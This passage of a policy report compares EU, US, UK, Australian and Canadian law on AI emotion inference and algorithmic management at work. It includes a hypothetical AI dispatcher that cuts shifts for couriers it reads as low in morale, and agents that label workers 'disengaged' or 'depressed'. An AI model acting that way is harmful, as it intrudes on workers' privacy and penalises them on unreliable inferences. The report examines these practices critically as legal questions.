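Once the rules apply, they will place more duties on vendors than on employers. According to Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, employers will mainly have to inform workers before using a high-risk system and ensure that people oversee it. Baker McKenzie's *European Union specific regulation of technological impact on the workforce ahead* describes the Act as primarily a product safety law and notes that it does not apply to management software outside its definition of AI. A simple program that dismissed anyone below a quota might therefore fall outside the Act.

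### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers people who get work through a digital platform, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers, even if they are self-employed. Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban applies whether the data comes from a face, a voice or a text message, and it has no exception for medical or safety reasons.

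The directive also gives platform workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a human may decide to suspend or end a worker's account.

Suppose two couriers work at the same depot, one on an ordinary employment contract and the other through an app. Each writes to an AI dispatcher, "I can't face another late shift", and the dispatcher records "low morale" and gives them fewer shifts. The Platform Work Directive forbids the platform from doing this to the app worker. On the Commission's reading, the AI Act does not stop the employer from doing it to the other courier, although data protection law may.

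The directive's simple wording could also cause trouble when a worker urgently needs help. If an app worker writes that he is thinking of killing himself, an automated system that registers this is arguably processing data on his psychological state. A court seems very unlikely to punish a platform for getting him help, but a careful platform would still keep such a message out of the system that assigns work.

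The directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still urging them to do so (*EU*, 2026). Madata.GR's *Νέο νομοσχέδιο στη Βουλή για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πλατφόρμες εργασίας* (2026), a news report that emphasises the transparency of platforms' algorithms, describes the Greek parliament's bill as passed on the day of the deadline. In a country that is late, a courier usually cannot rely on the directive in a claim against a private platform, so the strongest EU rule on emotional data does not yet protect everyone it was written for.

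### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly all personal data that organisations handle by computer. A note that a worker "seems low this week" is personal data, whether the agent inferred it from the worker's face or from an email. The worker can ask for a copy of the note and object to it, and the employer needs a legal basis for keeping it. An employer that collected the note for wellbeing cannot freely reuse it for discipline. These rules don't help when a worker's tone influences the agent without leaving a record, because the worker then has no data to request.

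#### Health data

The GDPR treats health data as a special category, but not data about emotions. Employers may process health data only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent, duties under employment law, or occupational medicine. The Court of Justice has interpreted the category broadly, to include information from which someone could deduce a person's state of health. A note that a worker is "annoyed about the rota" is ordinary data, but a note that they are "possibly depressed" is almost certainly health data, even if the agent is wrong. An agent that writes freely about workers' moods could easily create health records that nobody decided to keep.

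The two laws also define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification, but the AI Act has no such requirement. A voice recording that software analyses only for anger can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

#### Consent

An EU employer would be unwise to rely on workers' consent to solve these problems. Consent under the GDPR has to be free, and the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution on AI at work, calls free consent "highly unlikely" where power is clearly unequal. The American call-centre staff who signed a camera agreement to keep their jobs are an example of this imbalance. The resolution is not law, but it concludes that consent should not be a lawful basis for automated monitoring at work.

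Employers more often rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis, which requires them to weigh their own reasons against the worker's rights. Pape notes that the GDPR leaves room to interpret which kinds of employee monitoring are allowed and on what terms. Two employers with similar software could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and neither could be sure it was right until an authority investigated.

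#### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A dismissal would count as significant. But the article applies only to fully automated decisions, as Baker McKenzie points out, so an employer can avoid it by having a person take part in the decision. It probably wouldn't apply to the dismissal at Andon Market, since people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.

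The Court of Justice has made the article somewhat harder to avoid. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores banks use to decide on loans, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By analogy, if managers nearly always follow an agent's "disengaged" rating, the rating might count as the decision. This could matter in workplaces like that of the recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues, who felt that only disagreement with the software needed defending. The analogy will remain uncertain until a court considers an employment case.

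### The bank that read its callers

Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR against emotion software three years before the AI Act's ban took effect. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published the Hungarian authority's summary of the case as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

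Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and staff used the list to choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It did not tell callers about the analysis and had no technical means of letting them object.

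The bank's impact assessment had found that the system created a high risk to people's rights. The safeguards existed only on paper, and the authority concluded that the bank had known this when it went ahead. In February 2022 the authority found breaches of the GDPR's rules on lawfulness, purpose, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so lawfully, and fined it 250 million forints, about €650,000. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

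The case concerned customers, whose emotions the AI Act allows a call centre to analyse, so a practice that the Act permits can still break the GDPR. The system was built to find angry customers, but the law firm CMS reports in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* that the bank also used the results to rate the quality of its call handlers' work.

The authority did not rule that emotion analysis is always unlawful. If the bank had informed callers, let them opt out and reduced the risks, it might have been allowed to continue. The main difference between the two laws is that an employer cannot make a banned system lawful under the AI Act by explaining it properly.

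### Who has protection, and against what

| Rule | Face, voice or typing | Text | Who benefits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, emotion ban | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | Not covered, in the Commission's view | All workers and applicants | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, manipulation bans | Forbidden if significant harm is likely | Same | Everyone | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Allowed with safeguards if the emotion ban does not apply | Covered if the system manages people | Workers and applicants | 2 December 2027 |
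| Platform Work Directive | Forbidden in automated monitoring and decisions | Forbidden in automated monitoring and decisions | Platform workers only | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
| GDPR | Allowed on conditions | Allowed on conditions | Everyone | 2018 |

Employees have the least protection when a managing agent infers their emotions from text and uses the result in small decisions, such as who gets which shift. A single shift is unlikely to count as a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the high-risk rules will not apply for another year. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unfair schedules or excessive pressure.

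Enforcement is also split between national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with the law and enforce the AI Act's bans, and data protection authorities, which enforce the GDPR. Both depend a good deal on complaints, and workers cannot complain about software they don't know is being used. According to the Parliament's resolution, less than half of people in work say their employer told them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% received a detailed explanation. The Hungarian authority learned of Budapest Bank's system by chance, while handling another matter.

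### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of the platform rules to all workers. It had not proposed the act by 30 November 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that day that the Commission's executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would agree on a proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management.

No published draft settles what the Quality Jobs Act would do about emotional data. The European Commission's July announcement, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from "excessive monitoring" among the Commission's aims but does not mention emotions. A rule against excessive monitoring might cover an AI agent that scores every message, depending on who decides what is excessive. In August, Angene's *The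 EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reported that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI at work by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. It recommends a ban on processing data about workers' emotions and their psychological or neurological states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work*. Such a ban would close the gap for employees' text, because it would cover emotional data from any source. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management* describes an earlier committee draft that closely followed the platform rules, with bans on processing private conversations and on predicting whether workers will exercise their right to bargain collectively.

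Accounts differ on how firmly Parliament asked for legislation on algorithmic management. Pape describes the resolution as a call for a directive. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that members had removed a call for legislation after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. He expected this ambiguity to do little to end a deadlock inside the Commission over whether the Quality Jobs Act should cover algorithmic management at all. The Commission has since kept the subject on its list, so that disagreement seems to have eased, but it could still choose guidance over binding rules.

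The European Trade Union Confederation said, in a statement published by industriAll Europe, that the non-legislative options the Commission often favours would not bring the change workers need. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, warns that excessive regulation would harm competitiveness, and considers job quality in Europe generally good. Employers can also argue that the Commission should wait to see how the AI Act's high-risk rules work before adding more. That would now take longer, because those rules have been postponed to the end of 2027.

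The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until this month to write it into national law. At the same pace, even a strong directive proposed now would not protect ordinary employees until the end of 2031.

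## What does the law outside the European Union forbid and allow?

From 1 January 2027, California will forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions. Unlike the EU's ban, California's is not limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover inferences from emails and chat messages. Few other places have a rule aimed at emotion inference at work. In the rest of the United States, and in Britain, Australia and Canada, workers mostly depend on laws about disability, discrimination, privacy or safety for protection.

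### Stress scores and wellbeing chats under US federal law

The US has no general data protection law like the GDPR. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) comes closest to restricting emotion inference, because it limits the medical information that employers may seek from any employee, disabled or not. An employer may require a medical examination, or ask a question likely to reveal a disability, only if this is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". According to federal guidance reproduced in Corada's *When may an employer ask an employee a disability-related question*, the employer usually needs objective evidence that a medical condition will stop the person from doing the job or make them dangerous, so wanting to know how staff are coping would not be enough.

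Whether a stress score counts as a medical examination depends on how the software produces it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the ADA at work, and its *Wearables in the Workplace* (2024) lists blood pressure monitors, eye trackers and brain-activity sensors as devices whose use may count as one. A compulsory wristband that scores stress from the wearer's pulse would probably count too. Employers may still make workers use such devices where federal safety rules require it, and may offer them in a genuinely voluntary health programme. They must keep any medical data in separate, confidential files, so an agent that kept all its notes on a worker in one file would break the rule. The EEOC published this fact sheet in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, but the limits are in the ADA itself.

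A score based on the wording of messages is less likely to count as a medical examination, because it doesn't measure anything in the body. It might count if the label is close to a diagnosis. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that Rent-A-Center, a furniture rental chain, had conducted a medical examination when it decided promotions using a psychological test that can reveal mental illness. By that reasoning, labelling an employee "likely depressed" could count as a medical examination, while scoring their annoyance with the rota probably would not.

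A single follow-up question can make a lawful wellbeing chat unlawful. Employers may ask "How are you?", whether someone who looks tired feels all right, and how someone is doing after a bereavement, according to *Disability-Related Inquiries*, a guide from the California Chamber of Commerce. They generally may not ask about prescription drugs or ask broadly what impairments someone has. A managing agent could therefore write "You've had a hard week, are you OK?" but not "Are you taking anything for the anxiety?" Language models tend to ask follow-up questions, so an employer can't assume that an agent will stop before asking an unlawful one.

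The ADA also gives little confidentiality protection to workers who reveal a medical condition in answer to a non-medical question. In a 2012 case against the insurer Thrivent, a manager had emailed an absent worker to ask what was going on, and the worker replied by describing his migraines. An appeals court held that the email was not a medical inquiry, so the ADA's confidentiality rule did not cover the reply. The rule might also not protect a worker who mentions her depression when an AI agent asks why she is late.

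### Discrimination, faces and unions

US federal discrimination law mostly applies once an employer acts on a reading. The EEOC's examples include an employer who infers from a woman's heart rate or temperature that she is pregnant and then dismisses her, and one who fires someone for a raised pulse caused by a heart condition. The healthcare aide in Roemmich and colleagues' interviews described a colleague who had to reveal her pregnancy to explain her emotion readings. Employers may also have to make exceptions for disabled workers. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy. If a disability caused the hoarseness, she could ask to be assessed another way.

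An emotion detector that misreads some groups more often than others could break US discrimination law even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Proving this takes data on error rates, which employees seldom have. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though workers can still sue on their own.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a deliberate one. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed against Brainshark, whose software analysed faces in videos of sales pitches. The act does not cover messages or heart rates. Some courts also apply it only to scans that can identify the person, and an emotion detector may not need to identify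 anyone. The act lets an employer make signing the consent form a condition of the job, so the call-centre staff who signed a camera agreement to keep their jobs would have given valid consent in Illinois.

US federal labour law protects private-sector employees who discuss pay or conditions together, and forbids employers to spy on union organising. A stress score alone would not break this law, but using sentiment software to find out where staff are likely to organise might well do so. The California Federation of Labor Unions told legislators that Perceptyx, a survey company, had claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). An employer may also be breaking the law if it starts asking about grievances during a union campaign, for example in a wellbeing chat, and implies that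 it will fix them.

In 2022, the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel issued a memorandum arguing that intrusive monitoring could itself be unlawful if it would discourage organising. Littler's *EEOC Fact Sheet on Wearable Technologies Indicates Growing Concern over Employee Monitoring* cited the memorandum in December 2024 as a sign of regulators' concern. Her successor withdrew it in February 2025, so the older rules against spying remain, but the broader theory has no official backing.

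### California bans the inference

California's Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids an employer to use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". It also forbids using such tools to collect neural data, which is measurements of nervous system activity. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), defines a surveillance tool as anything other than direct human observation that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour.

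Because "communications" is on that list, a program that scores the mood of staff messages appears to be unlawful. The law therefore covers written text, which for managing agents is the most important gap in the EU's ban. In the earlier example of a worker who says "Fine, I'll do Saturday" in a flat voice, the law would treat a recording and a transcript the same way.

The act probably doesn't stop an agent from replying kindly to a worker who sounds upset. The act forbids using a tool *for* recognising emotions, and an employer could say that the agent is for scheduling. That defence would be much weaker if the agent wrote "seems resentful" in its notes and consulted them later. No court has considered the point, but the act's wording roughly matches the distinction between incidental and explicit inference.

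The safety clause is harder to interpret. It says that the ban does not prohibit a surveillance tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" in the ban. This could mean that safety tools may infer emotions, or that they are lawful only if they do not. The April version explicitly stated the second meaning, but lawmakers later removed that wording, which favours the first. The difference matters for SmartCap, the drowsiness headband, which the committee's analysis named as an example of neural data collection. It may therefore be lawful in California only under the safety clause. A camera that watches a driver's eyelids measures fatigue and is probably outside the ban.

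Lawmakers narrowed the bill a good deal before passing it:

- The April version covered independent contractors. The act covers only employees, so it excludes most ride-hailing and food-delivery drivers in California, as well as job applicants.
- The April version also banned inferences from a person's gait and inferences about workers' protected activities, such as organising. The final act does neither.
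- Workers could have sued under the April version. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that the Senate removed their right to do so.

The exclusion of contractors is almost the reverse of the EU's position, where people who work through apps have the broadest protection.

Business groups had opposed the bill partly because they thought it would outlaw useful tools, such as analytics that detect shouting or calls for help, and software that flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Some of their concerns were about provisions that legislators later dropped. Software that recognises a cry for help can respond to the sound without inferring what anyone feels. Software that labels a call handler "aggressive" comes closer to what the ban covers, and the label could be as wrong as the anger flags that the customer support worker in Sum and colleagues' paper received.

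The act has no exception for wellbeing, training or consent. An employer who wanted to offer staff a voluntary stress detector to support their wellbeing might therefore have to rely on the safety clause, or argue that stress is a physical state rather than an emotion.

Penalties under California's AB 1883 are up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) notes that the total depends on whether authorities count violations per employee, per use or per incident. For a call centre with 200 staff, one violation per employee would cost up to $100,000, and one per employee per shift would cost up to $2 million over 20 shifts. Even the higher figure is far below the EU's maximum fine, though either would be a significant expense for a small firm.

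### California puts a human behind dismissals

In 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, a broader bill that would have regulated software used in employment decisions. He objected that its notice requirements were too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). SB 7's successor, SB 947, requires notice only after an employer has used such software to discipline or dismiss someone. Newsom signed it on the same day as AB 1883, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

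Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can request a description of their data that the system used. If a case reaches court and the employer clearly used such a system, the employer must show that it complied or did not rely primarily on the output.

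Andon Market is in San Francisco, so its next dismissal could fall under this law. Had the law applied to the earlier dismissal, Luna's recommendation would have counted as the output of an automated system. The shop's records showed the lateness, so the recommendation would have been easy to corroborate. But Andon Labs would also have had to tell the employee in writing that it had relied primarily on an AI, or be ready to show that it had not. Whether it had could be hard to establish, because staff supplied some of the facts and prompted the agent to reconsider.

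Corroboration is weaker protection when the evidence is open to interpretation, and the reviewer may use the same data as the system. Someone checking a "disengaged" label could reread the employee's messages, find them curt and agree, even though he would have thought nothing of them without the label. If disengagement counts as an emotional state, AB 1883 should prevent some of these labels from being created.

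SB 947 also forbids using an automated system to infer protected characteristics, which in California include mental disabilities. An agent that concludes from a worker's messages that she has depression would probably break this rule, even if no one acted on the conclusion. An earlier draft would have banned systems that try to predict employees' future behaviour, but the final act forbids only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it.

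The act does not cover shifts, pay or hiring. California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions that will cover hiring and employment from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when software decides without meaningful human involvement. A shop the size of Andon Market would be exempt, and a large chain could avoid most of the rules by having a competent manager review each decision.

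### Colorado, New York and other states

Colorado regulates consequential decisions rather than inferences. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it in April 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April and that the governor signed a narrower replacement in May. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

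Suppose a managing agent in Denver reads a worker's messages, rates him "disengaged" and recommends not renewing his contract. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the employer must have given notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the decision, the employer must explain the software's role in plain language. The worker can ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, who must not simply default to the software's recommendation. But the employer has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

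He can also correct factual errors, such as a wrong absence count. He cannot demand a correction of the "disengaged" rating, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correct. An emotion inference is all three, so that right is least useful for the data most likely to be wrong.

The act exempts routine scheduling unless it materially affects things like pay or access to work. It therefore probably doesn't cover an agent that gives someone a worse shift because he sounds unhappy, though it might if the agent cut his hours enough to reduce his income.

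Businesses and privacy groups both want changes to the rules that Colorado's attorney general is drafting. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a promise that can fairly be criticised as not binding. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups want stronger rules.

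New York relies mainly on notice and audits. A state law requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. New York City requires an annual bias audit of software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote. A tool that rated candidates' enthusiasm would need this audit. But the audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it could fail to show that a tool judged everyone's enthusiasm equally badly.

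Illinois's amended civil rights law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in employment decisions. AI Law Tracker lists the law as in force since 1 January 2026. An older Illinois law requires consent before AI analyses a video interview. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut now requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI played a part. None of these laws stops an employer from scoring the mood of staff messages.

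*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who said after the bills passed that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That is too strong, given the ADA and the rules on union surveillance, but it is close to right for a managing agent that reads only text.

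### The federal attempt to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. The order criticised Colorado's original act by name. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes the order as one of the pressures on the state while the act was under challenge.

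An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado act and California's privacy rules to take effect on 1 January. Employers in those states would be unwise to count on the federal government to block these requirements.

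California's emotion ban could still become a target because it applies only to tools that use AI, so an opponent could describe it as the kind of state AI law the order was written to stop. California could reply that it regulates how employers treat employees, which states have long done. The Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can change a law without a final ruling, because the state replaced its act while the case was pending.

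### United Kingdom

Britain has no ban on emotion inference at work, but the version of the GDPR it kept after leaving the EU covers text as well as faces. In October 2022 the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against emotion analysis technologies. It said that they might not work yet, or ever, and that it had not seen one that met data protection requirements. The warning puts the burden on an employer to explain why its product is different.

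Under the regulator's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, an employer needs a lawful basis and a clear purpose, must use the least intrusive method that would achieve that purpose, and must normally tell workers. It must also assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high, as they would be with emotion software. As in the EU, consent is rarely a good lawful basis.

The regulator has applied this reasoning to another biometric system. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 workers, because the company had not shown why it could not use less intrusive methods such as ID cards. An employer who wants to read faces for stress would face a similar question about why it could not use anonymous surveys and workload data instead.

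British rules on automated decisions are now looser than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows employers to make significant decisions entirely by software if workers can learn about the decision, challenge it and get human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health, so they may apply when software labels a worker "depressed" but not when it labels one "frustrated".

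### Australia

In May 2025, a parliamentary committee in the state of Victoria reported that the law had not kept up with workplace surveillance. The committee cannot make law, but it recommended one that would require employers to show that surveillance is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and to notify and consult workers. Such a test would make it harder to justify the function creep that Ballot Jones described at the University of Melbourne. In the meantime, Victorian employers have a general duty to control psychosocial hazards, and Australia's federal privacy law exempts most records that private employers keep about their staff.

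New South Wales treats management software as a safety risk. In February 2026 its parliament passed amendments on "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. Businesses that use these systems to allocate work must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the systems do not endanger workers' health. They must consider whether a system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive monitoring or discrimination. Union officials may also inspect the systems when they investigate suspected breaches.

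This New South Wales law does not mention emotions, but it could cover harms that the EU's ban would miss. The system in one patent described earlier would send the angriest callers to the employees who are best at calming them. If the software inferred only the customers' feelings, the EU ban would probably not apply. An inspector in New South Wales could still ask whether the routing overloads those employees, whatever the software measured. But somebody has to show a risk to health, so the law would be hard to apply to a company that quietly keeps mood scores and never uses them. An older state law does require 14 days' notice of computer, camera and tracking surveillance.

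### Canada and the platform work treaty

Ontario requires employers with at least 25 staff to state in a written policy how and why they monitor workers electronically. The rule does not limit what employers monitor or what they do with the results, so an employer could score everyone's messages for mood and still comply by disclosing this in the policy.

Quebec gives workers more protection. An organisation that makes a decision entirely by automated processing must tell the person, explain the main reasons on request, and let them put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. An organisation may also collect only the personal information it needs for its purpose, even if the person consents to more. An employer would therefore have to explain why it needs to know how a worker feels.

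The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. In 2025 its members agreed to work towards a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The draft provided for platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and for human review of important decisions, such as suspending an account. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it.

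### Who regulates the inference, and who regulates its use?

| Place | Drawing the inference | Acting on it | Does the protection reach text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Forbidden for employees from January 2027, with an unclear safety clause | Human check and notice for discipline and dismissal from July 2027 | Apparently yes |
| Colorado | No specific limit | Notice, explanation and some human review of major decisions from January 2027 | Yes, for major decisions |
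| Illinois | Written consent for face scans and voiceprints | No discriminatory use of AI, and notice | Only the rules on use |
| New York | Notice of monitoring | Bias audits for hiring and promotion in New York City | Partly |
| US federal law | Limited if it amounts to a medical examination | No discrimination, and no spying on organising | Mostly the rules on use |
| United Kingdom | Must be necessary and proportionate | Safeguards for automated decisions | Yes |
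| New South Wales | Notice of surveillance | Must not endanger workers' health | Yes |
| Victoria | No specific limit | General duty to control psychosocial hazards | Yes, if there is a risk to health |
| Ontario | Written policy on monitoring | No limit in the monitoring rules | Yes, but only disclosure |
| Quebec | Must be necessary for the stated purpose | Explanation and a chance to be heard on automated decisions | Yes |

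Of the places in the table, only California forbids the inference outright, while Britain and Quebec place substantial conditions on it. Colorado and New South Wales mainly regulate what follows from it. Ontario's monitoring rules regulate neither the inference nor what follows, and many American states lack even such rules. In those states, an employer may not have to tell anyone if its AI manager scores only the tone of messages and uses the scores only to assign shifts.

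## Would a ban, consent or collective bargaining draw the line best?

A ban works best for emotion scores that reach the employer, because workers can't safely refuse scoring on their own and unions have so far negotiated few limits on it. Consent can work when the employer sees neither the readings nor who agreed to them. Collective bargaining suits questions whose answers differ between workplaces, such as how a company reports stress by team, but many workers have no union to bargain for them.

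### Who wants what

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a ban on intrusive practices such as "the processing of non-work-related personal ...", according to *Artificial Intelligence already out of control in workplaces, MEPs warned*, a statement published by Estonia's union confederation, EAKL. This wording leaves a loophole, because a hotel chain could argue that a receptionist's mood is work-related if guests notice it. The European Parliament's proposed ban avoids this problem by covering all data on workers' emotions.

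Some unions would rather negotiate. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), whose members include call-centre staff, says its goal in bargaining is "not to stop new technologies" but to win guardrails, including protection against invasive surveillance. In a statement published by the office of US senator Chuck Schumer, Salaam reported for the union that workers of colour had described bias in systems that are supposed to judge empathy, and that the systems failed to recognise some pronunciations.

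The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, took a middle position. In *Calidad del empleo y de las condiciones de trabajo* (2026) (roughly, "Quality of employment and working conditions"), adopted by 157 votes to 77, it backed clear limits on tracking emotional data at work. It also supported extending the principles of the EU's platform work rules to all workers, "with the necessary adjustments", but did not say whether the adjustments would keep those rules' ban on processing emotional data. An amendment to drop the extension failed by 99 votes to 128.

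In January 2025, employers' representatives on the EESC argued in a counter-opinion to its *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025) that existing EU law already regulates AI at work sufficiently and that AI can protect workers, for example by giving early warnings of stress and fatigue. The counter-opinion lost by 112 votes to 136, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*.

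Arnet (2026) reports in *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* that software makers often recommend using monitoring to help workers improve, not to punish them. But these recommendations don't bind employers, and a vendor usually sells the same dashboard to those who ignore them.

### Would better software weaken the case for a ban?

Supporters of a ban argue that the software is often wrong, that reading people's feelings would be intrusive even if it were accurate, and that workers can't refuse without risking their jobs. Better software would address only the first objection. If that were the only one, a vendor with good enough test results could fairly ask lawmakers to lift the ban.

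A more accurate detector is more intrusive. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, most of those flagged were not in distress, so anyone flagged could plausibly say the detector was wrong. A perfect detector would flag only the 50 workers in distress, and none of them could plausibly deny it. Errors therefore give distressed workers some privacy, but they also harm the workers who are wrongly flagged.

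Accuracy would also make the helpful uses more helpful. A perfect detector could find someone in crisis whom surveys and rotas miss. That person would probably be better off if the reading went to a confidential counsellor, but a manager choosing whom to make redundant could use such readings to get rid of people just before they fell ill. Greater accuracy therefore increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, which strengthens the case for keeping the readings from employers.

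An employer pays for attendance and, in customer service, for a friendly manner, which it can check by listening to a call or asking customers. It does not pay the worker to feel friendly, so it has a much weaker claim to know whether she does. An opponent could reply that nobody objects to attendance records for being too accurate, but those records cover something the employer pays for.

Arnet argues that the more an employer imposes on workers, the stronger its justification should be, and that higher productivity is not enough to override their dignity. Someone who cares only about total welfare could disagree if the gains were large and widely shared. Such gains would be hard to show on current evidence because monitoring, as Arnet notes, raises output in some cases but can also lower it by damaging trust and morale.

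### The comparison with a human boss

Human managers already judge how their staff feel, often badly, and nobody checks them. A supervisor who decides that a quiet employee is sulking can give her bad shifts for a year without recording why. If software had scored her mood, there would at least be a score to request, challenge and test for bias. The EESC's members said that AI could help expose prejudice in human decisions if developers made it transparent and people supervised it properly. They also warned that discrimination by software can look more objective, and so less troubling, than discrimination by a person.

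The comparison with a human manager holds up poorly once an agent manages many people. If an agent receives ten messages a day from each of 1,000 workers, it will receive 2.2 million messages over 220 working days. A person who spent ten seconds judging the mood of each would need more than 6,000 hours, or over three years of full-time work. Few employers would have paid for that, so workers had a kind of privacy that no law gave them. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that algorithms can expand managers' powers beyond what traditional supervision could sustain.

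Software's mistakes also last longer. A supervisor's bad impression may fade, or change after a conversation, while a stored score stays the same until someone deletes it. An employee whose boss wrongly thinks she looks angry can move to another branch, but if software makes that mistake and every branch uses it, moving probably won't help.

The comparison with a human supervisor supports an agent that notices a message sounds upset, replies kindly and keeps no note of it, as a decent supervisor might. It does not support constant scoring of workers' moods, because most people would call it harassment if a supervisor sat beside a worker all day and wrote down her mood every few minutes.

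A ban on scoring workers' emotions might give false reassurance, because a worker's tone could still influence the AI manager without being recorded. An employer could check for this without scoring anybody, by sending the AI manager the same invented request in cheerful and in miserable wording and comparing the answers.

### What a ban would block

The employers' counter-opinion gives the example of devices that take biometric measurements to make sure workers aren't tired enough to cause an accident, a protective use that the EU's ban already allows. The ban blocks most early warnings of stress outside dangerous work, but judging by the trials so far, workers lose little from that.

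A better example for employers would be a stress monitor that a company buys for its staff, where only the staff can see the readings. The EU's ban seems to forbid this, although the power gap between employer and worker matters much less when the employer never gets the data. Lawmakers could exempt such tools without weakening the rest of the ban.

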